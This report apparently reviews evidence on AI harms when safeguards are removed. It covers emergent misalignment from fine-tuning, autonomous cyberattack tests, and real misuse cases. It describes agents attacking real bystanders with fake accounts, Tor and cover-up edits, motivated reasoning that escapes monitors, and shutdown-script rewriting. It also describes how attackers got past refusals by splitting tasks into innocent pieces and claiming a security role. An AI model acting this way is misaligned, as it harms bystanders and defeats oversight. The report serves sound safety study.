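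This suggests that a model often learns the narrow task first and becomes broadly misaligned only if training continues. But early stopping did not work for the medical data. Misalignment appeared after about 39% of the training progress on average, and no model reached 90% without becoming misaligned. So early stopping is most useful where the danger is already smaller.

Customers of hosted models may not be able to choose when to stop fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't get copies of GPT-4o from partway through fine-tuning from OpenAI, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

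Stopping training early may leave some of the misalignment in place. When prompted to be malicious or evil, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers nearly as often as the fully trained model and about twice as often as the secure-code model. Under the same kind of prompt, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 was much closer to its secure-code counterpart. Early stopping seems to have prevented most of the misalignment in DeepSeek but only hidden it in Qwen.

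Mixing ordinary data into the fine-tuning set may also reduce misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned 8- and 9-billion-parameter models on datasets that were half harmful advice and half ordinary conversations. Only one of six combinations of model and dataset produced significant misalignment. It is unknown whether this would protect a much larger model.

Corrective training is less reliable than it looks. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a misaligned GPT-4o did almost perfectly on the standard questions after training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, but it still gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions when the prompt resembled the original coding data. Rao and colleagues at first found that about 40 good examples were enough to repair their model, but the good answers were longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of this rapid recovery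 disappeared.

### The limits of data screening

Anthropic's *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a small research model. A provider that rejects harmful training data therefore might not prevent emergent misalignment.

Fine-tuning data can misalign a model without looking dangerous. Chen and colleagues built ten datasets of flawed answers that an AI safety monitor would not flag, including one of financial forecasts stated with far too much confidence. Each dataset also made GPT-4.1 worse in ways it was not designed to teach. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that subtly wrong answers misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than obviously wrong ones, so a screen that catches only obvious errors could miss the more harmful data.

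Leading AI models are also poor at predicting the outcome of fine-tuning from a sample of the data. Chen and colleagues tested 17 models, which scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A system that combined an AI auditor's reading of the dataset with results from earlier fine-tuning runs scored 0.80. That is accurate enough to flag datasets for closer testing, but not to approve a dataset without testing it. The researchers also used the system to remove suspect examples from ordinary chat data that had passed OpenAI's filter. Models trained on the remaining data usually did better on multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear.

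### Fine-tuning a large model only to reduce refusals

Some customers have a legitimate reason to want fewer refusals. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that a defence ministry might fine-tune a model to refuse less and end up with one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. They did not test this case, because they trained their models on insecure code and reckless advice rather than on acceptable answers to questions the models used to refuse.

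The closest evidence, OpenAI's study of a version of GPT-4o trained never to refuse, is less alarming. The model volunteered some harmful responses of a narrow kind, but it became broadly misaligned only after further training on bad data. Willingness to answer does not seem enough to cause emergent misalignment, even in a large model. The greater danger probably comes from the customer's training examples. Training on accurate answers from a weapons specialist should be much safer than using a downloaded collection of reckless ones, even if both reduce refusals equally well.

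Removing refusals can have other side effects, such as changing a model's judgement on tasks it never refused. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two open-weight models with versions edited to suppress refusals. Each week, the models predicted whether 60 Polish shares would rise or fall, a task the originals never refused. Given the same evidence, the edited versions predicted a rise 12 and 7 percentage points more often than the originals. Misplaced optimism is much milder than a wish to harm people, and both models had only 26 to 30 billion parameters.

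A customer with a very large model has more reason to check for such changes, and can't detect them from refusal rates. It is better to fine-tune a second copy on harmless examples in the same style and compare the two on unrelated questions at several points in training. Some of the prompts should resemble the training data, since misalignment can persist on those prompts after it has disappeared on others. If the model will have tools, the customer also needs to test how it uses them, because the scores in these studies are mostly based on what models write.

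## Tests of autonomous agents with safeguards switched off

An agent without safeguards can take harmful steps itself, whether or not anyone asked for them, while a chat model without refusals can only produce text. To test an agent, researchers have to give it tools and a task and record what it does.

In October 2024 Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues released AgentHarm, a benchmark of openly malicious tasks that agents attempt with simulated tools. They found that simple jailbreaks made leading models comply, and that the jailbroken models could still finish the tasks. Newer tests use whole simulated networks and can take an agent more than a day.

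### Attacks on a simulated company

The clearest way to isolate the effect of capability is to remove the same safeguards from several models and give them the same task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, did this with three OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results.

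AISI calls such networks cyber ranges, and its earlier ones contained a weak route planted for models to find. One of them, The Last Ones, simulated a small, poorly defended company. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted route. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing it, and AISI expected it to remain difficult for some time.

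Both Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs are still consistent with a true success rate of 74%, which is within the 95% confidence interval. But the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released only in July, is far too large to be due to chance.

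An attacker who removed GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards would therefore have gained little against this network, though AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompts. With either Astra model, the same attacker could have taken over the network for a few hundred dollars. The price affects how many people can try such an attack and how often. At the median costs, $10,000 would pay for about 23 successful runs with GPT-6 Astra and about 60 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

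Tests of single skills show a much smaller difference. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% on short network attack tasks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On finding and exploiting software flaws, the rates were 100% and 85%. Such differences compound over a long attack. A model that succeeded at each step 85% of the time would complete only about 4% of its attempts at a twenty-step attack. Nobody has measured the success rate of each step in Zero Energy, so compounding is only a plausible explanation for the larger difference there.

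Another possibility is that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked one necessary skill. AISI reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. If breaking the network required this kind of original research, skill with known techniques would not have been enough.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models had no login credentials but effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold. The results are therefore better evidence that the models can move through a network than that they can break in from outside. The error presumably helped GPT-5.6 Sol too, so it doesn't explain the gap between the models.

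The network also had no security team monitoring it and responding. This might have mattered more to the comparison, because Irregular found almost no difference in the models' ability to avoid detection (52% for GPT-6 Astra and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol). GPT-6 Astra might lose part of its advantage on a network with active defenders. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

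Other features of the test could have made it harder or easier. Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the agents had fewer ways in but also less to search. They also had no internet access. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that always succeeds may be able to do considerably more than the test requires.

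AISI reported no matching runs with the safeguards on, so the test doesn't measure the safety gap. It also compares two leading models, and a small model would presumably have failed much earlier.

The consultancy Booz Allen ran a wider comparison of 18 models. Scores ranged from 80 for Claude Mythos to 4 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. In the harder of two tests, the models started without credentials, and only Mythos took control of the network. Different developers made these models, so differences in refusals could account for some of the range.

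The ranking also depended on the software around the model. Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 13 by itself, but its result when Booz Allen paired it with cheap attack software cast doubt on the ranking. Better tools may therefore let an attacker compensate for some of a weaker model's limitations. A low score for a model working alone is not good evidence that it is safe to release without safeguards.

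### The attack on a real software project

In Zero Energy, the agents attacked the targets AISI had given them, whereas an agent in another AISI test four months earlier had attacked people who were not involved in that test.

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. The agents had to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data in a simulated network. AISI gave them internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

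In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which compromises a piece of software to reach the people who use it. The agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the change. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. When someone publicly questioned the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

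The agent used the anonymity network Tor to get around restrictions on the code-hosting site GitHub. This traffic alerted AISI's security team on 28 July, and the team stopped all the runs within an hour. The maintainer had already refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

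AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that such actions occurred in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs.

These rates are less precise than they look because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. One agent's misconduct can therefore make misconduct easier for later agents, an effect with no real equivalent in tests of chat models.

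Similar incidents have happened in tests of other Claude models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but it had been given access by mistake. The models again ran without their usual cyber safeguards. One case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so the problem predates Mythos 5.

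Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. That suggests such incidents are rare, although many of the agents in those transcripts probably had neither internet access nor a reason to attack anything.

### What removing the safeguards contributed

The safeguards AISI switched off were classifiers, which are separate from the model, so switching them off doesn't change what the model tends to do. In its later account of the incident (AISI, 2026), the institute treats Mythos 5's behaviour as a failure of alignment.

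Classifiers might still have prevented the attack. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the classifiers on Anthropic's generally available Fable models block penetration testing and the writing of attack code. Similar classifiers would probably have stopped much of AISI's exercise, including the parts AISI wanted. Removing them let the agent get far enough to do harm, but doesn't explain why it chose to target a bystander.

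The internet access was at least as important, because no agent could have reached the maintainer without it. The programmer Simon Willison considers the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that the agents had open internet access and no classifiers. This is a fair criticism of the test, but it doesn't explain why the models behaved differently. All seven had internet access, and five took no unsanctioned actions.

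The task may have encouraged the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. AISI had also not specifically told agents not to use the internet or deceive people, because this had not seemed necessary. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

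Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to separate these causes by replaying the incident. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their earlier work, because a model can only take in a limited amount of text. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added facts to it, some of which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, or that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, so it couldn't harm anyone.

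Given about four added facts and asked separately, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged that the attack was outside its task and would harm a real person. But when left to continue the task, it kept attacking, including in all 25 replays with 16 added facts. A lack of information therefore can't fully explain the attack.

A direct prohibition had a much larger effect. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary with 16 facts, the model continued in only 3 of 25 replays. The lack of such an instruction was probably an important cause of the incident, and one would have been easy to add. Still, the prohibition failed in 12% of replays, which makes it a weak safeguard for an agent that can attack real people.

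Mythos 5 also tended to find reasons to believe that its targets weren't real. When the researchers asked it whether the maintainer was real, in 90% of its answers it cited the project's instruction file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the target was planted, but many human programmers use such files. In 12% of answers, it took dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had deployed the model in June 2026.

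Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it finish its tasks, though they acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect. Mythos 5 made such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

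This kind of reasoning can also weaken the safeguards that remain. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning may find a harmless explanation for a harmful act. Anthropic concluded that, for this reason, its monitor would probably have missed the behaviour in one of its incidents.

None of these experiments compared the same model with and without classifiers. The AI safety organisation Concordia AI ran this kind of comparison on a DeepSeek model. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model attempted to rewrite its own shutdown script at a rate of 40% without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them.

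The guardrails therefore reduced attempts by about 70%. This is more direct evidence that removing guardrails matters than anything from the July incident, because the same model was tested with and without them. The article doesn't name the model or give the number of runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The comparison also covers only one model, so it can't show whether guardrails matter more as capability increases.

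### Whether misconduct rises with capability

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security challenges to find out how common the July behaviour was, and ran eight models on them several times. Each challenge specified a permitted target and started the agent with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers counted how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead. Cyber classifiers were off for every model.

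| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
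| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

With the same safeguards removed from all eight models, the rates ranged from 0% to 60%. The models' own tendencies therefore make a large difference, and removing the classifiers does not by itself make an agent attack outsiders.

Some of the results support a link with capability. The rate rose from 8% in Opus 4.8 to 60% in the more capable Mythos 5, and from zero in GPT-5.5 to 7% in GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% in GPT-6 Astra. Opus 4.8's rate might have been higher in a longer test, since it reached its text limit in 153 of 200 runs.

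The reasons in the right-hand column suggest how greater capability could increase misconduct. When GPT-5.5 stopped short, it mainly cited practical difficulties, such as the trouble an agent might have opening an account on a website. A more capable model with the same tendencies might overcome these difficulties. A low rate of misconduct in a weak model may therefore mean only that it isn't good enough to misbehave successfully. Greater ability wouldn't necessarily increase misconduct in a model that stops because it recognises the attack as harmful.

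But the Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. Mythos 5.1 attacked in one of 300 runs and Opus 5.5 in none. Pogorelec reports a similar drop in tests that used a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

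This improvement did not come from a loss of ability. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. The model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. If the sandbox results carry over to ordinary use, developers can make agents both more capable and better behaved.

These results may not carry over to real-world use, because the newer models are also better at recognising tests. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would look safe in these experiments but could still be dangerous elsewhere. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs of the simulated challenges, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Mythos 5.2 mentioned suspecting a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes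 its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Test awareness could explain the whole improvement only if the models recognised more than 90% of the tests. This assumes that a model never attacks when it recognises a test, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 did when it voiced no suspicion, which is at most about 61% of the time. To reach its 1% attack rate, Opus 5 would have to recognise the test in about 98% of runs. On the same assumptions, Mythos 5.2 would have to recognise about 92% of the sandbox scenarios to bring the rate down from 39% to 3.1%.

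Those figures are high but possible, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards about the purpose of the challenges, it identified them at least partly as alignment tests 45% of the time, compared with 2% in its unprompted reasoning. The question may have prompted some of those answers.

Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute it to better alignment. Some real improvement seems likely, but the tests don't show how much.

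A model's awareness of being tested can also inflate the measured rate of harmful behaviour. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. If it attacked because it took the situation to be fake, its 32% attack rate could overstate how often it would attack a real person. Even so, the attacks were outside its assigned task, and Mythos 5 had attacked a real maintainer in July while describing that person as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model describes its situation as a simulation.

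The replays are another reason to be careful with the low rates. GPT-5.5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 rarely or never delivered malicious code in the 100 challenges, but all three frequently continued the July attack when they received the summary of Mythos 5's earlier work. The replays counted preparation as well as actual attacks, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But a model may also be more willing to continue an attack that appears to be its own than to start one. If so, an agent that takes over a long task from another model could continue that model's misconduct.

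A model with a lower rate of misuse can also cause as much harm in total. At the sandbox rates, Mythos 5 would misuse outside credentials or files 390 times in 1,000 runs, and Mythos 5.2 would do so 31 times. The newer model would cause as many incidents if people ran it about 13 times as often, which could happen if companies gave it much more work because it is more capable. Each incident might also do more damage.

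## Cases from deployed models

Cases from deployed models show what people try to do with the models they can get, and how far they succeed. The effect of capability is hard to isolate in these cases, because attackers rather than researchers choose the task, the targets and which safeguards to remove, and nobody repeats the attack with a weaker model for comparison.

### The Fable 5 bypass

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, and both were offline three days later. It released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work, and Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks, to the public.

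Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and Amazon told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the bypass to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary. The next day, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the bypass or withdraw the models.

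At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how much ability the bypass had unlocked. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

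The government's case is known mainly from a letter and officials' remarks. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The privacy association IAPP quotes a senior official who called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, another official accuses the company of not taking the request seriously enough. A source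 close to Anthropic disputes parts of that official's account, including the claim that the company's executives were hard to reach. The government and Anthropic had also been fighting for months over military use of the company's models, so the dispute may not have been purely technical.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing Amazon's report with Amazon and the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found the same flaws when the company tested them. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, but Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned this code. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

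For these outputs, an attacker would have gained almost nothing by bypassing Fable 5's safeguards instead of using a weaker model. In the formula for added harm, *p*₁ was no higher than *p*₀. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

However, a task that every model can do doesn't show how the models differ. Amazon's report showed what its researchers obtained with the technique, but someone else might have obtained more. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to its Mythos-class models. But as Anthropic described it, the technique was essentially asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. Someone could have made the same request about other code, with flaws that only Fable 5 could find. The best check would be to try the technique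 on code whose flaws weaker models are known to miss.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The service sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Since Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities, the classifier probably did little to keep this particular information from attackers. It was more useful for preventing them from applying the same technique to harder problems.

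The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that Lutnick, in a second letter, reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic had agreed to inform the government of malicious activity and to work with it on protocols for future models.

### Why a partial bypass may release little

Fable 5's classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A user can therefore bypass them and still get answers only to harmless requests near the boundary, and Anthropic puts the Amazon finding in this category. A more serious jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour. The most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours, and Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5 at the end of June.

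The difference is large for attacks with many steps. In an invented example, an attack has five steps, each requiring a different kind of help, and an attacker succeeds at each step 10% of the time alone and 80% with an unguarded model.

| Steps on which the model helps | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.001% |
| One | 0.008% |
| Four | 4% |
| All five | 33% |

Unlocking one step makes success eight times as likely, but still very unlikely. Most of the model's value to this attacker comes from unlocking nearly everything. Someone who edits the refusals out of an open-weight model may come close to that, because the edit can affect many kinds of request at once and no classifier backs up the refusals. The UK AI Security Institute's tests on the Zero Energy network, run with the cyber safeguards switched off, are a better guide than Amazon's findings to what an unguarded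 capable model can do.

The calculation changes if the attacker is already skilled. An attacker with an 80% chance at four of the steps and 10% at the fifth succeeds 4% of the time without the model, and 33% of the time if the model raises the chance at the fifth step to 80%. A narrow bypass is therefore most useful to professionals who lack one ability. Foreign military intelligence services, the users Lutnick's letter named, are more likely than most to fit that description. This makes the government's concern easier to understand, but the government would still need evidence that the bypass let those services do something they couldn't already do.

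### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

The episode showed that companies and governments had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. In June, Anthropic proposed one with four criteria and was drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Question | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | It significantly speeds up even experts |
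| Breadth | On how many tasks or targets does it work? | One technique unlocks many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns it into a working attack? | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | It is already public |

In the fuller draft that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return, the four scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can't lower the final level, but they can raise it, for instance if a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software.

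If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, the scoring stops and it is rated informational, however easy and widely known it is. The Amazon finding, as Anthropic describes it, would get this rating. Capability gain corresponds to *p*₁ − *p*₀ in the formula for added harm, while ease and discoverability mostly affect *N*, the number of attempts.

The score on this criterion depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used logging software. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but the same output would score zero today because every security scanner detects it. Scoring jailbreaks this way is reasonable for deciding how urgently to respond to them, but like other measures of marginal risk, the score also falls when rivals release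 models with weak safeguards.

The draft also depends on judging the gain correctly soon after someone reports a jailbreak. During the June dispute, Anthropic and the government would probably have disagreed about the score on the first criterion, and the other three criteria wouldn't have resolved the disagreement.

### An espionage campaign with Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected attackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

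The attackers used Claude with its safeguards in place. They got past its refusals by telling it that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and by using software to divide the attack into small technical tasks that looked innocent on their own. Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity, and the company then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them.

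Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested attack code, tried stolen passwords on other systems, and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main transitions, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

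Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which used up some of the time Claude had saved them. Anthropic regards this unreliability as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The agent's ability mattered because the agent could keep track of a long operation and decide what to do with each result. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs, and people would have had to do far more of the work if the model could only explain how to use them. In an operation that Anthropic had identified in June 2025, people were much more involved in directing the AI. But the attackers in this case also built software that coordinated the agents and kept records between sessions,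 so the model's ability explains only part of the autonomy. A weaker model in the same software might also have done some of the work.

### Attacks in 2026

The Hacker News (2026) reports that an unskilled, Russian-speaking criminal used commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 FortiGate devices, which protect company networks, in 55 countries. Amazon's security team observed the activity from 11 January to 18 February 2026, during which the attacker compromised an average of about 15 devices a day.

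The attacker got in through login pages that were exposed to the internet and protected only by weak passwords, without exploiting any flaws in the devices' software. Security Affairs' *AI-powered campaign compromises 600 FortiGate systems worldwide* quotes Amazon's finding that the attacker "largely failed" at anything beyond the most straightforward, automated methods. More advanced attempts mostly failed against targets that had patched or strengthened their systems. AI increased the number of easy attacks the attacker could carry out but didn't make the attacker good at hard ones. The Astra models took over Zero Energy, which was also a hardened network, in every completed run, so a similar criminal using Astra without safeguards might have got further.

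Claude also stopped refusing during a breach of several Mexican government bodies, including the federal tax authority and the national electoral institute. The security firm Gambit found that Claude first warned the user about malicious intent, then complied and executed thousands of commands on government networks (Claims Journal, 2026). An objection at the start of a long task offers little protection if the agent then complies and does the work.

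Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of this kind of misuse, covering activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One operation, consistent with Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The attackers designed agents to monitor whether security products detected their malware and, if so, to rebuild it until it went undetected. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied victims' files without human involvement. In one intrusion, the group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

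People still chose the targets and intervened mainly to refine the automated workflows. Defenders normally slow such a group by learning to recognise its tools, which forces it to build new ones. Agents make new tools easier to build, so this defence becomes somewhat less effective.

Smaller groups also ran large campaigns. One French-speaking activist attacked 42 European political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and gained internal access to at least 14 of them. In a criminal operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic concludes that such campaigns would previously have required teams of skilled operators.

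In several of the most serious breaches, a person directed every step, so Anthropic treats autonomy and harm as separate. Autonomy makes attacks faster and cheaper, but the damage also depends on what the victim has to lose. Most of the methods were familiar, such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices.

All these operations used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or the Mythos-class models. Attackers evidently didn't need the most capable model to do serious damage. But one criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. This is modest evidence that professional attackers think capability matters, since the group presumably expected the model to be worth the effort.

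### Images, fraud and modified open models

Making sexual images of real people requires no planning, long-term memory or skill with computer networks. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator released in 2022, had only about a billion parameters and ran on home computers. Their filter for sexual content was a separate piece of code that users could disable.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, examined one dark-web forum for its 2023 report *How AI is being used to create child sexual abuse imagery*. It found that users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Analysts assessed the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and confirmed that 2,978 broke UK law. The charity warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then produce as many images as they wanted offline,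 where they could not be detected.

In February 2025 Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced 25 arrests in an operation against a group that distributed AI-generated images of child abuse. The investigation covered 19 countries and identified 273 suspects. Europol's director warned that people could make such images with little technical knowledge.

For adults, the best figures concern the models used to make the images. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable model versions fine-tuned to depict identifiable people, 96% of them depicting women. Users had downloaded these versions almost 15 million times since late 2022. Making one took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on an ordinary computer. Many of the versions were intended for making sexual images, though not every download led to one.

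Model capability affects the harm from AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery until the output is realistic enough to convince, after which a larger or more intelligent model would add little. Small models reached that point for still images years ago, but early open models couldn't produce video well. The IWF found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. More searching may explain some of the increase, but better video models probably explain much of it.

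Fraud can also succeed with AI of limited ability. In early 2024 Hong Kong police reported that an employee of a multinational company, later identified as the engineering firm Arup, had paid out about HK$200 million (US$25 million) after a video call with faked versions of senior colleagues. The fraud required realistic faces and voices and an employee who believed them, but no AI that could reason or act by itself. It isn't clear that the criminals had to remove any safeguards. More capable models can help with other parts of a fraud, and Anthropic's 2026 cases include a network of fake dating apps that someone built with Claude to defraud users.

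Modified text models are also easy to obtain. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in the newsletter *Transformer* that in July 2026 one hosting platform carried more than 6,500 models labeled as having their safeguards removed. The platform removed one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained. Petropoulos and colleagues count hundreds of modified versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss alone.

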